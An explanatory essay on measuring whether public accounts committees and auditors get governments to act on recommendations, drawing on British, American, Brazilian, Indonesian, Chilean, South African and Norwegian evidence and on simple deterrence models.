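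Elston and Zhang used the first 14 progress reports to track the 524 actions that departments had accepted from the committee's 2010–12 work. By November 2020 departments had reported 93.7% of them as implemented. The government had withdrawn its acceptance of 2.7%, new reports or policy changes had overtaken 1.5%, and departments had given no update on another 1.5%. Only one action, on debt collection by the education department, was still in progress.

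The government took years to carry out the recommendations. Staddon cites an NAO report from 2013, when the government had implemented 58% of the recommendations from that session. The NAO expected the final figure to be 90%, which was close to the actual result.

Elston and Zhang could assess punctuality for only 110 of the 524 actions, those for which both a target date and a completion date were available. Departments finished about a third of the 110 within six months of the original target, early or late, and about two-thirds within 12 months. They looked more punctual against their revised targets, with another 11 actions finished within six months and none more than 24 months late.

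Two-thirds of 110 is about 73 actions, or 14% of the 524. If departments also finished every undated action on time, the share would be about 87%. So the proportion of accepted actions that departments completed within a year of the target could be anywhere from 14% to 87%. *Implementing Public Accounts Committee Recommendations* (2023), a journal article on the same material, concludes that the progress reports give detailed information on what happened to many individual recommendations but weak information on overall timeliness and quality.

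Departments' responses varied with the type of recommendation. They were fastest and most thorough when the committee asked them to change their internal management, or to issue guidance and control the public bodies they oversee. Requests to manage contractors better or to disclose information came in the middle. Departments were slowest, and finished the smallest share of recommendations, when the committee asked for analysis, research or data.

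Elston and Zhang attribute this partly to the time research takes. They also mention that departments tend to report research as complete before anyone knows the results. That is a little puzzling, since premature claims should make implementation look faster, unless the researchers discounted them. Departments did best on recommendations they could carry out by themselves with a memo or a reorganisation.

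### Two doubtful completions

Elston and Zhang give two examples of what they call possible gaming.

Personal budgets let people who receive social care decide how to spend the money for it. In November 2011 the committee recommended that the Department of Health clarify its rules on these budgets and develop a complaints process. The department accepted the recommendation, then revised its timetable three times and settled on a target of April 2016. When it certified the action as complete, it had dropped the appeal system it had promised and offered only to do more work on appeals by April 2020.

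The other case concerns flooding. Early in 2012 the committee asked the government to release the information it used to evaluate local flood authorities' plans for managing risk. This was a fairly simple request for disclosure, but the environment department, Defra, set a vague target of evaluating the plans within three years. It then closed the action early without doing the evaluation, and pointed to material that was already public.

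Timeliness is especially hard to measure in Defra's case, because an action that a department abandons ahead of schedule can look like one it finished early.

Elston and Zhang did not have the resources to compare every request with what the government delivered, so they don't know how common such cases are. If departments had overstated one in five of their claims, the real implementation rate would be 75%. They want the Treasury to set explicit rules on when an accounting officer may report an action as implemented, and to make departments identify any part of a recommendation they have dropped. The health department would then have had to list the appeal system as abandoned.

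Nearly all of these records predate the Treasury's June 2020 instructions on target dates. Repeating the study on later sessions could show whether the instructions helped.

### Nearly 90% against 40%

The usual evidence for the committee's influence is the share of its recommendations that the government accepts. According to Elston and Zhang, departments accept nearly 90%, compared with 40% for the House of Commons' departmental committees, each of which follows one department and can question its policies. Staddon puts the acceptance rate at 82% for the accounts committee in 2012–13, counting partial acceptance, and at 70% for governments across the Commonwealth.

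The 40% is an average from research published in 2011, and the rate varies by subject. In a review of earlier work on select committees, Caygill cites a 1993 study by Hawes in which the government accepted 60% of recommendations on environmental policy. Hawes also concluded that a committee's influence can be indirect and slow, and several other researchers have objected to using acceptance as a simple measure of impact.

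Staddon argues that the accounts committee's requests are easier to accept because the department has already agreed the facts and because the committee does not ask the government to change the policy itself, whereas a departmental committee may.

Suppose, for illustration, that departments accept 95% of requests to fix a procedure and 30% of requests to change a policy, whoever makes them. A committee with 92% of its requests about procedure would have an acceptance rate of about 90%, and one with only 15% about procedure would have a rate of about 40%. The two committees would be equally persuasive, and the whole gap would come from what they asked for. Those mixes are rather extreme, so easier requests probably don't explain everything, but they could explain a lot.

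Departments fully or partly accept 96% of the NAO's own value-for-money recommendations, even though the NAO cannot hold public hearings. This also suggests that much of the committee's high acceptance rate comes from the auditors' work and the kind of recommendations it leads to.

A fairer comparison between committees would sort the recommendations by type, as Elston and Zhang did, and compare those of the same type. They suggest using their data to study the accounts committee's supposed advantage over the others. Such a comparison would still not show whether a hearing achieves more than the audit report would have alone.

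### The same audit with and without a hearing

To measure what a public accounts committee adds, a researcher would need to compare audit reports that went to the committee with similar reports that did not, and check how many of the auditors' own recommendations departments had implemented in each group a few years later.

Comparing the NAO reports that Britain's committee takes up with those it does not would probably overstate the committee's effect. The committee tended to pass over reports covering several departments, which are probably the hardest to act on anyway. The comparison could instead understate the effect if members choose the worst failures.

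Choosing reports at random would deal with both problems. Each year the committee could set aside the reports it must examine, list the others it might take up, and pick from that list at random. Its plan to choose some reports at random for recall sessions offered a similar opportunity, because a researcher could have compared progress on those reports with progress on those not chosen.

The experiment would need about 350 recommendations in each group to reliably detect a rise in implementation from 60% to 70%. In practice it would need more, because recommendations from the same report tend to succeed or fail together. The committee would probably have to keep drawing lots for several years.

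Nobody appears to have made this comparison for NAO reports, by lottery or otherwise. The closest evidence comes from two American studies of congressional hearings.

In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2017) collected 14,431 problems at federal agencies and recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year and whether it recurred the following year. Problems that had a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar problems that did not. He estimates that hearings prevented about 47 of the 656 problems in an average year from recurring.

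One of his examples, about tyres, shows why he needed so many cases. After faulty Firestone tyres caused more than 100 deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 that gave the road safety agency new duties. In January 2002 an inspector general criticised how the agency was carrying them out, and Feinstein follows four of the problems:

| Problem | Hearing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Database of defects behind schedule | Yes | Solved |
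| Rule on tyre pressure warnings late | Yes | Persisted |
| Peer review needed | No | Solved |
| Cost overruns | No | Persisted |

Across the four problems, the hearing made no difference to the score. The agency did finish the first phase of the database within nine months of the hearing, so anyone who looked only at the database would conclude that hearings work.

Feinstein's method has two weaknesses. According to the published version, *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), about 80% of the problems came from inspectors general, who work inside the agencies. Most of the others came from newspaper editorials, and a few from GAO's lists of management challenges. A problem can also disappear from these sources without being fixed, because the inspector or newspaper moved on to something else.

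Congress also did not choose hearing subjects at random. Feinstein found that hearings were more likely when a committee's political views were close to those of the whole chamber, which made it more believable that Congress would pass a law if the agency did nothing. The agencies in his data therefore probably had more reason than usual to listen, and a hearing on a typical subject might achieve less.

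Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, avoided the problem of disappearing criticism by using the dollar value of improper payments as their outcome. These are payments that the government should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, such as an unemployment benefit paid to a fraudster. Agencies estimate their rates by checking samples of past payments, and the estimated total for fiscal 2022 was $247 billion. Members of both parties want the figure to fall, so nobody has to choose between the parties' ideas of success.

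They compared the change in an agency's rate after one of its officials testified with changes at other agencies over the same years. The rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each year after the hearing, or about 0.17 when they looked at individual programmes. It seemed to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because officials had started looking harder for mistakes.

These effects are small. Ban and Hill give the example of a highway programme that made $697 million of improper payments in 2021. Even a fall of 0.2 points would have left $598 million of improper payments. Congress held 80 hearings on improper payments between fiscal 2003 and 2021, yet the average rate for the programmes that had to audit their payments rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021.

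The estimates also depend on the statistical method. When Ban and Hill assumed a single lasting change after a hearing, they estimated a fall of 1.5 points, which would be substantial. When they used a newer technique that avoids comparisons with agencies that had already had hearings, the results were too uncertain to show a substantial effect. They found no sign that Congress was calling agencies whose rates had recently changed, though they could not entirely rule out selection bias.

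The two studies can be reconciled. A hearing can shame an agency into finishing a late database, which is a single job with a clear end, but it can do less about millions of payments that depend on claimants, contractors and old computer systems. Elston and Zhang found a similar pattern in Britain, where departments did best on changes within their own control.

The two American studies make it plausible that a hearing has some effect of its own, probably a modest one. However, neither is about a public accounts committee or tested whether agencies implemented an auditor's recommendation.

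### Malaysia and the 2016 evidence review

Abu, Zazili and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Public Accounts Committee (PAC) Reports on Government Accountability*, examined how the Malaysian government responded to its committee's recommendations. They analysed 22 of the 23 reports the committee issued from 2019 to 2022, along with the government's published replies, and found 104 issues. Government agencies had acted on 68 of them (65%) and had agreed to act on another 29 but not yet done so. The researchers found no response to the other 7.

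The researchers combine the 68 and the 29 into a response rate of over 90%, and take this as a sign that the committee is important in holding the government to account. But that rate shows only that agencies usually reply. The 65% is more useful, although it relies on the government's own account of what it had done, and the study has no comparison group to show what agencies would have done without the committee.

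The 65% is not comparable with Britain's 93.7%, which leaves out rejected recommendations and allows departments at least eight years to act. Some of the Malaysian reports were only about two years old when the study came out.

The most common Malaysian issues were weak internal management (34), contracts with suppliers (19), and the need for more research or data (15). One item on guidance and control concerned Khazanah, the state's investment fund, which lost RM6.3 billion in 2018, its first loss since its creation in 1993. The committee asked the finance ministry to ensure full compliance with the law, especially on financial procedures. Even if the ministry did so, the fund could lose money again, because a fund can follow every procedure and still make bad investments. A count of issues gives this one the same weight as a request for a missing document.

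Evidence from other countries is thin. Mills and de Lay (2016), in *Legislative Oversight in Public Financial Management*, reviewed the research for Britain's Department for International Development. They looked for studies published since 2005 on low- and middle-income countries in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia. Of the 35 they found, 24 met their quality standard, and only four of those were specifically about public accounts committees.

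All four were statistical comparisons across countries, and they found that effective committees tend to go with good government. Mills and de Lay point out that the cause could run the other way, since a well-governed country may be more likely to set up a good committee. Some of the evidence also came from surveys of committee chairs, who are unlikely to call their own work ineffective. But the chairs were more positive about some results, such as getting information to parliament, than about others, such as new laws or prosecutions, which makes their answers a bit more believable.

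The reviewers were not surprised to find no experiments, since researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments to countries. They also found virtually no evidence on whether oversight improved public services in the long run. They suggest that experiments would be easier at the local level. A country could, for example, introduce public hearings in districts in random order and compare the early districts with the later ones.

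### The United States without such a committee

Congress has no public accounts committee to take up GAO's reports one after another. In fiscal 2025, GAO published 671 products and its experts testified 46 times before 31 committees and subcommittees, about one appearance for every 15 products. Agencies nevertheless implement 78% of GAO's recommendations within five years, by the latest count.

In Elston and Zhang's data, departments reported implementing about 491 of the 524 actions they had accepted. The committee had made 615 recommendations, including those the government rejected. If actions and recommendations were counted in the same units, departments implemented roughly 80% of all the committee's recommendations, almost the same as GAO's 78%.

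This comparison favours the British side in some ways, because British departments had at least eight years to carry out recommendations and reported their own results, whereas American agencies had five years and GAO checked theirs. However, the British committee may ask for harder things than GAO does. The comparison is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a committee greatly increases the proportion of recommendations a government carries out.

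American agencies still face hearings, however. Feinstein counted a median of 221 critical hearings a year by House committees and 82 by Senate committees in recent Congresses, and GAO presumably had no part in most of them. So the American record shows that a government can do without a dedicated accounts committee, but not that it can do without legislative oversight.

The overall implementation rate may also be a poor measure of what a committee adds. Suppose that departments would implement three-quarters of recommendations without any pressure, and that hearings matter only for the most difficult fifth. If hearings doubled the share of those that departments implemented, from 20% to 40%, the overall rate would rise by only four points, from 75% to 79%. A different mix of recommendations could easily cause a change that small, so it would be hard to tell from the overall rate that the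 hearings had worked.

### Effects that nobody counts

Staddon argues that counting recommendations may understate the committee's influence. Officials who expect the committee to question them may manage money more carefully, which leaves auditors with less to criticise and the committee with less to recommend.

Deterrence would also distort a comparison of reports with and without a hearing. A department whose report gets no hearing this year knows it could be called next year, so it may behave almost as well as one that has just had a hearing. Ban and Hill make the same point about Congress. They measured the effect of one more hearing when every agency already knew it could face one, so they could have found a small effect even if the whole system had a large one.

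This argument is reasonable but hard to disprove, and its supporters could use it to explain away any disappointing result. The main evidence for deterrence in Britain is testimony from people who saw that officials dreaded appearing before the committee.

Some evidence from a different setting counts against it. Mills and de Lay describe a study of community audits in one Indian state, where local people checked how officials had spent public money. The audits may have uncovered problems, but the auditors had no power to punish anyone. Wrongdoers adapted to the new system, and the audits did not appear to deter them. Stealing from a village project is very different from running a department badly, and a British permanent secretary has more of a reputation to lose in public. But the study shows that the prospect of being found out is not always enough to deter wrongdoing.

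The best opportunities to measure deterrence come when a previously exempt body becomes subject to scrutiny. Staddon notes that this happened with the BBC's accounts and the royal household's spending, which the NAO and the committee can now examine. A researcher could compare how such a body handled its money before and after the change, using similar bodies whose status stayed the same as a control. The auditors and the committee usually begin scrutinising a body at the same time, so this would measure their joint effect. Isolating the committee's effect would require a parliament that already had an auditor and later created a committee to question officials about the auditor's reports.

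## Deciding what should follow when a recommendation is ignored

If a hearing has only a modest effect, as the American studies suggest, a department that has decided to wait can probably get through one or two without acting on the recommendation. Somebody then has to decide whether to keep asking or to use a stronger power. Most of the stronger powers belong to legislatures, ministries and courts, so the auditor mainly has to persuade one of them to act.

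### Responses in order of force

The order here is rough, since a large budget cut can hurt more than a small fine.

| Response | Who can do it | What the official stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the finding | The audit office | A little reputation |
| Write to the head of the body | The audit office or a committee's chair | The head's good opinion, and some legislators' |
| Recall the witness | A committee of the legislature | More reputation, in public |
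| Withhold money | The legislature or, in Britain, the Treasury | Part of the budget |
| Legislate | The legislature | The choice of whether to act |
| Order repayment | A court or, in some countries, the auditor | Personal savings |
| Prosecute | Prosecutors and criminal courts | Job, savings or liberty |

Repeating a finding takes little effort, and GAO does it systematically. Since 1990 it has kept a High-Risk List of government operations especially vulnerable to fraud, waste or mismanagement, and the 2025 edition has 38 entries. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, told a Senate subcommittee in *Confronting High Risks and Fiscal Challenges* (2025) that efforts to fix the listed problems had produced over $811 billion in financial benefits in 20 years. But as of December 2025, agencies had not fully implemented 593 of the 4,441 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010. Deloitte's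 analysis of GAO's older recommendations found no benefit from repetition, although auditors mostly repeat themselves about problems that are hard to fix.

GAO goes a step further with its priority letters, which it addresses by name to the head of the agency and copies to the relevant committees of Congress. The letters to NASA show how their effect can fade. In June 2024 GAO reported that NASA had implemented four priority recommendations in the previous year and had five left. By August 2025 it had implemented two of those five, according to GAO. By August 2026 it had implemented none of the remaining three, and GAO had added a fourth. One of these four, made in December 2019, is to estimate the full cost of Artemis III, which NASA had planned as the programme's first crewed moon landing. NASA probably implemented the easier recommendations first, so the later letters dealt with harder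 ones. Still, a third letter about the cost estimate seems unlikely to succeed after two have failed.

GAO also reminded NASA in that last letter that Congress can put pressure on agencies, and GAO helps Congress identify ways to do so. The Senate hearing where Dodaro spoke was about implementing GAO's recommendations, as the title of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *From High-Risk to High Reward* (2025) makes clear. But the auditor was the one testifying, and an agency that is late in carrying out recommendations has more to fear when its own head has to testify.

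If a department is late in carrying out a recommendation because it has too few staff, withholding money will delay it further, and the people who use its services may suffer more than the official who ignored the auditor. Legislators can limit the damage by holding back only a small part of the budget, preferably from the office responsible, until it delivers a particular document or result.

Legislation is appropriate when officials have no power to carry out a recommendation or have openly refused to. Passing a law takes a lot of legislators' time, which is one reason Congress has left so many of the suggestions GAO has made to it unresolved.

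Repayment and prosecution can rarely be used to enforce the recommendations in a performance audit, because a ministry can often ignore them without breaking the law. A ministry that takes eight years to reduce its stock of empty houses, for example, has not necessarily done anything illegal. The auditor can pass evidence of fraud to prosecutors, but has no such evidence when a ministry has only failed to produce a plan.

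### When a hearing is enough

A simple model can help in choosing between these responses. Economists have used versions of it to study crime since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. Suppose an official compares the cost of acting with what is likely to happen otherwise:

> The official acts if: cost of acting < chance of being noticed × loss that follows

The official personally bears the burden of acting, such as extra work or a quarrel with colleagues. The loss could be embarrassment, a missed promotion or a fine. Both are measured in points, and all the numbers are invented.

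Now suppose that an auditor has made three recommendations. Publishing some figures would cost the official 2 points, reorganising a team would cost 6, and ending a contract with a supplier who has powerful friends would cost 30. The official's choice depends on the response they expect:

| Expected response | Chance of being noticed | Loss if noticed | Expected loss | What the official does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
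| None | 10% | 10 | 1 | Nothing |
| A letter to the head of the body | 30% | 10 | 3 | Publishes the figures |
| A hearing | 50% | 20 | 10 | Also reorganises the team |
| A hearing and a certain penalty | 50% | 80 | 40 | Also ends the contract |

A hearing is enough for the first two recommendations. The third requires a bigger loss for refusing, however carefully the auditor checks, because even an official who was certain to be noticed would lose only 20 points by refusing but 30 by acting.

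The last row assumes that a penalty always follows, which is unrealistic. Suppose that an official who is noticed loses 20 points from the hearing and has only a 10% chance of a penalty worth another 60. With a 50% chance of being noticed, the expected loss is 50% × (20 + 10% × 60), or 13 points, and the official keeps the contract. To change the official's mind, the penalty would have to follow in more than two-thirds of noticed cases. If the auditors noticed every case, it would have to follow in only one-sixth of them. Better checking can therefore partly make up for unreliable punishment, as long as the penalty is large and is sometimes imposed.

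Making officials lose more for ignoring a recommendation does not help when they cannot act because the change needs a new law, more money or another department's cooperation. When an official thinks the auditor is wrong, a hearing is a good place to find out who is right, whereas a penalty would enforce the auditor's view even if it was wrong. An official who expects to change jobs next year may give the loss little weight, unless the committee calls people back after they move.

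### Being found out and being punished

It is hard to tell whether officials respond to the prospect of being found out or to what happens to them afterwards. The best evidence comes from studies of corruption and other misuse of public money in Indonesia, Brazil and Puerto Rico, most of which used some form of random selection. None measured whether anyone carried out an auditor's recommendation. Stealing makes an official richer, while ignoring a recommendation usually just saves trouble, so a smaller loss may be enough to deter an official from ignoring one. But theft is a crime and delay usually isn't, so ignoring a recommendation would seldom lead to the heavier losses in these studies.

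*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to surface dirt roads with government money, typically about $8,900 each. A village normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the government. Olken chose some groups of villages at random and arranged for them to be told, before construction started, that they were certain to be audited.

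He then made his own estimate of the theft. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. The team also built four short test roads to see how much material disappears when nobody steals any. He compared the result with the village's accounts to find the share of spending that was missing.

In villages not threatened with an audit, about 28% of the spending on roads was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30%. Villages that the auditors visited during construction did no better than those that had only been warned, which suggests that the threat caused the reduction and the auditors' corrections added little.

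Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the threat was mostly one of exposure. The auditors read out their results at an open village meeting, and officials they caught stealing might have to return the money in public. This had a real effect, but almost a fifth of the money still went missing even though an audit was certain. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly missing paperwork or irregular tenders, which would have been hard to use in court.

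The effect was strongest where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that missing spending there would fall to about 6%. So exposure worked best where somebody could soon act on it.

Olken also tested publicity without an auditor by having hundreds of invitations sent out to the village meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending did not fall measurably. Villagers reduced the theft of wages, which they could check for themselves, but not the theft of materials. A public accounts committee without an audit report could easily have the same difficulty.

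**Purchasing and clinics in Brazil.** Since 2003 the Brazilian government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. In May 2009 it told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. Zamboni and Litschig designed the experiment with the audit agency, and their paper *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018) compares the results in these municipalities with those in ordinary ones.

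The higher risk of being audited reduced the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved by about 10. It had no detectable effect on health services, where patients still reported clinics closed during opening hours and absent doctors. Nor did it affect fraud in a cash benefit for poor families, which was already uncommon.

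The extra risk of an audit was the same for all three activities, so Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to punishment. A purchasing official who breaks the rules can lose the job, pay a fine and go to prison. Officials must also document every step of a purchase, which gives prosecutors evidence. A health worker who skips a shift can at most lose the job, and auditors have only patients' accounts as evidence. Families who claim the benefit already have neighbours who can see how many children they have.

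This is probably the closest any of these studies comes to separating the effect of punishment from that of exposure, although clinics and purchasing offices differ in other ways too. Raising the risk of an audit by 20 percentage points in Brazil also had about as much effect as raising it by 96 points in Indonesia. The comparison is loose, because Zamboni and Litschig counted all the money covered by an inspection as affected if the auditors found any corruption in it. But a more serious threat of punishment in Brazil is a plausible reason why the smaller increase had a similar effect.

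The same audits have a political effect. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan studied 373 Brazilian municipalities whose mayors could stand for a second term in 2004. The lottery had decided whether each municipality's audit results were published before or after the election.

Publishing audit reports before the election made little difference on average. But it reduced the chance of re-election by seven percentage points, or 17%, for mayors with two reported cases of corruption, and by almost 14 points for those with three. Where there was a local radio station, publication reduced the chance by 11 points for mayors with two cases and raised it by 17 points for those with none. Voters apparently assumed that every mayor was a bit corrupt, and punished only those who were worse than expected.

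All of these mayors had been caught, but they faced consequences only if voters knew in time, and radio helped with that. Voters can't remove a permanent secretary, so for officials, the person who needs to know is whoever decides on their next job.

By 2015, Brazil's audit lottery had selected some municipalities more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that auditors had visited before with those they were visiting for the first time. A past audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action, such as a police raid or a mayor's conviction, 20% more likely.

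To find out why, Avis and colleagues looked at second-term mayors, who could not run again. These mayors did not respond noticeably less than first-term mayors, so fear of the voters can't explain most of the effect. The researchers then built a statistical model of how mayors and voters behave, and used it to estimate that 72% of the reduction came from the consequences mayors expected outside elections, chiefly legal action. In simulations, making the legal consequences 10% more severe reduced corruption by about 10%. Making audits 10% more likely reduced it by about 9% among second-term mayors and 15% among first-term ones.

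The 72% estimate depends on the model's assumptions. It also doesn't cleanly separate the effect of courts from that of shame, because the non-electoral costs include damage to a mayor's reputation. But the pattern fits Zamboni and Litschig's results, and the audits had the largest effect on legal action in municipalities with their own court.

Avis and colleagues found that a past audit had no measurable effect on mismanagement, which they counted separately and which included faults such as badly completed documents or poorly stored food and medical equipment. This result gets less attention, but it matters more for recommendations, because such faults seldom lead to punishment and are closer than theft to what a performance audit usually reports.

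Officials below the mayor may face even weaker consequences. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that senior municipal officials in Brazil kept their posts even after auditors had reported strong evidence of corruption, although the law allows severe sanctions. Management improved for about four years after an audit, but only in highly corrupt municipalities. So an audit can improve management without a penalty, at least for a while and where there is a lot to improve.

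**Elections in Puerto Rico.** Puerto Rico audits its municipalities on a timetable known in advance, so some mayors have their results published just before an election and others just after. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) reports that corruption was considerably lower where the audit came before the election. Zamboni and Litschig's summary of the study puts the reduction at about 67%.

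The improvement did not last. In later audits these municipalities were as corrupt as the others, even though their mayors had won re-election more often. The audits had helped voters choose mayors who behaved well while their re-election depended on it, and those mayors stopped once it no longer did. A department may likewise behave well until the recall hearing is over.

Exposure may also have less effect when misconduct is normal. In Bobonis and Kessler's *Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance*, politicians care about their reputation and self-image as well as about elections, but how much a bad report hurts them depends on how their peers behave. If most departments miss their deadlines, being named as one of them is not very embarrassing.

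Together, the studies suggest that exposure alone has some effect, especially when people with power over the official are watching, and that a credible threat of punishment adds a lot. The evidence that either one improves ordinary management is much weaker.

### Procedures that are easy to defend

Punishing more people, or exposing them more often, can also make them worse at their jobs. There is good evidence of this from Chile, where the government was encouraging public bodies to buy through open auctions, in which any qualified firm can bid. Audits should have helped to move these bodies away from giving contracts directly to a supplier they had picked.

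Audits in Chile probably led public bodies to use fewer auctions and more direct contracts. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) compared bodies whose scores were just above and just below the cut-offs at which the audit agency became more likely to audit them. These bodies are otherwise much alike, so a difference in what they did next is probably due to the audits. Audited bodies justified more than half of the shift to direct contracts as emergencies, and they gave more contracts to small firms, local firms and firms that had supplied them before. Prices probably rose too, although the study could compare them only for some products.

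The reason was the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks for an auction and between four and seven for a direct contract. If a careful official got 2% of steps wrong, the auditors would have a 66% chance of finding at least one mistake with 53 checks, but only a 10% chance with five. An official who wants a clean report therefore has a reason to avoid auctions. The gap in checks was smaller in the audits the researchers examined, but auctions still went through a little more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and had twice as many recorded infractions.

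None of this required heavy penalties. In a survey, purchasing officers said formal penalties were fairly rare. Yet 73% thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of their income the next year. They worried about their careers, what others thought of them and their own self-respect. This suggests that exposure matters to officials even in a country with little corruption, which is encouraging for auditors who can only publish findings. But it also means that auditors who count infractions can drive officials away from the better procedure without fining anyone.

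An official could respond to a recommendation by writing a convincing progress report instead of acting on it. Suppose the official would lose 6 points by really reorganising the team, but only 1 by writing the report, which would also reduce the chance that inaction is noticed from 50% to 10%. If being noticed means losing another 20 points, the official expects to lose 3 points in total by writing the report, and so writes it. Tripling the 20-point loss to 60 would raise that total to 7 and make reorganising the better choice. The auditor could also raise the total to 7, without increasing the 20-point loss, by checking well enough that the report reduced the chance of being noticed only to 30%.

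Gerardino and colleagues suggest remedies such as better checklists, and audit rates or penalties that vary by procedure. The equivalent for a committee is to judge an official on the result the recommendation was meant to achieve, and to treat small mistakes made on the way more lightly than a decision to do nothing.

### South Africa's certificates of debt

South Africa has gone further than most countries by letting its auditor penalise officials who fail to act. The Auditor-General could previously only report and recommend, and reported the same faults for years. The Public Audit Amendment Act of 2018, in force since 1 April 2019, added powers that apply when auditors find a "material irregularity". This means a breach of the law, fraud, theft or a breach of fiduciary duty that has caused, or is likely to cause, a material financial loss, the misuse or loss of an important public resource,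 or substantial harm to a public body or the public.

The process has several stages:

1. The auditors notify the body's accounting officer, who has 20 working days to explain what they are doing about it.
2. If the response is inadequate, the Auditor-General puts recommendations in the audit report with a deadline. The office can also refer the matter to another public body, such as the police, to investigate.
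3. If the accounting officer misses the deadline, the Auditor-General can order remedial action, which is binding. Where money has been lost, the order tells the accounting officer to work out how much and recover it from whoever was responsible.
4. If the accounting officer fails to do that, the Auditor-General can issue a certificate of debt, after hearing the officer's side. The officer then owes the state some or all of the money personally. The minister or other political head responsible for the body has to collect it.

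The final penalty is for ignoring the auditor, and it can fall on an accounting officer who had no part in the original loss. The officer has several chances to avoid it first. In terms of the model, officials know they have been noticed, and they stand to lose more at each stage.

However, the process covers only irregularities, so a South African department that runs a lawful programme badly can still ignore a recommendation to run it better, much as a British one can.

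The Auditor-General issued no certificates of debt in at least the first four years. The office credits the process with recovering or preventing billions of rand in losses, mostly because accounting officers acted at earlier stages. It has also reported that in most cases these officers had done nothing about the irregularity until they received its notice. This is consistent with the threat working, and resembles what happened in Indonesia, where villages stole less after a warning.

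It is weaker evidence than Olken's, though, because the office itself judges how much money the process saved, and some accounting officers who acted after a formal notice might have acted on an ordinary audit finding anyway. The office introduced the process gradually, beginning with a small group of public bodies. If it had picked that group at random, researchers could have compared those bodies with the rest.

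One of several serious objections to the new powers is the risk of self-review, which makes Britain's NAO cautious. South Africa's law reduces this risk because an order to recover lost money leaves most of the method to the accounting officer. Some risk remains because the Auditor-General also decides whether the officer has complied.

Another objection is that the risk of personal debt may deter capable managers. Some South African municipalities already struggle to find qualified managers, and a good candidate may not want to take over a body with years of unexplained spending. A new accounting officer is not liable merely because a predecessor lost money, but does become responsible for trying to recover it. That could be very uncomfortable if the politicians who appointed the officer were involved in the loss.

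The debt may also be impossible to collect. Suppose a department has lost R200 million and its accounting officer earns R2 million a year. The state will never get most of the money back from the officer, so a certificate for the full amount deters the officer no more than one for R10 million. The politician who has to collect the debt may also be a friend of the officer, or may not want the case reopened. This makes the penalty less certain, which in the model matters as much as making it smaller.

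The most practical worry is that officials will stop believing in a penalty they never see. Each year without a certificate of debt gives them a reason to think one less likely. Olken's auditors faced a similar problem, and visited one village in each area early in construction so that the others could see the audits were real. The Auditor-General could do the equivalent by choosing a clear case in which an accounting officer refused to act, issuing a certificate of debt, and making sure the money is collected.

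## Getting the people responsible for a fund to act

South Africa's Auditor-General can issue a certificate of debt because every public body there has one accounting officer to receive it. Responsibility for a large investment fund usually falls to several parties: a legislature, a ministry, a board and a team of executives. Each can act on an audit finding but also has a respectable reason to leave it to another.

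### Who can act, and how each can pass it on

| Who | What they can do | Why they might say it is somebody else's job |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Change the law, question the minister | The minister answers for the fund |
| Finance ministry | Rewrite the fund's mandate | Ministers must stay out of investment decisions |
| Board | Set internal limits, replace the chief executive | The fund kept to its mandate, or the executives never told the board |
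| Executives | Change the investments, the systems and the outside managers | The board approved it, or the system chose it |

Most of these reasons are sometimes true, so they are hard to challenge at a hearing. The ministry's reason often has the force of law. Many countries forbid ministers to interfere in a fund's investments because a government might use them to rescue a failing company just before an election.

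A public accounts committee usually questions whoever controls the department, but this works less well when a fund is protected from ministers' orders. A minister or permanent secretary can truthfully reply that they may not order the fund to sell anything, and the fund's managers can truthfully reply that they follow the mandate, not the committee. The ministry writes the mandate, however, so a committee should get further by asking the ministry to add a rule to the mandate than by complaining about an investment.

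### Norway's oil fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil income abroad. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2021* (2021), the ministry is formally responsible for the fund, Norges Bank (the central bank) runs it within the ministry's mandate, and parliament has endorsed the key choices. A Supervisory Council elected by parliament oversees how Norges Bank is run.

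A dispute over the fund's 2008 accounts shows how a finding passes along this chain. The fund lost 23.3% that year, its worst result up to then, and trailed its benchmark by 3.4 percentage points. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Riksrevisjonens rapport*, the report of parliament's scrutiny committee, sets out the national auditors' findings. At the end of 2008 the fund had securities worth about NOK 534 billion out on loan, over 23% of its assets, and neither the ministry nor the bank had written overall rules for this lending.

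The fund also put borrowed money at risk through some of its lending. Suppose it lends a trader shares worth NOK 100 million, takes NOK 100 million in cash as security, and buys bonds with the cash. If the shares and the bonds both fall by 10%, the fund loses NOK 20 million on an original holding of NOK 100 million. This kind of borrowing, known as leverage, came to more than NOK 100 billion in 2008. The auditors did not think the leverage was in line with what parliament had decided, and called it "reprehensible" that nobody had told parliament more about it sooner.

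The ministry accepted that it was still responsible for work it had delegated. But it said that the missing rules were not a matter for its level, that the bank's executive board should have set internal guidelines, and that it could not and should not steer the bank in detail. Parliament's finance committee had already agreed that the bank needed some freedom, so the ministry could cite that committee when it answered another. The auditors replied that a framework for more than NOK 100 billion of borrowing is hardly a detail. They were right, and the bank's independence was a poor excuse, because the bank could still choose which shares to buy under a general limit.

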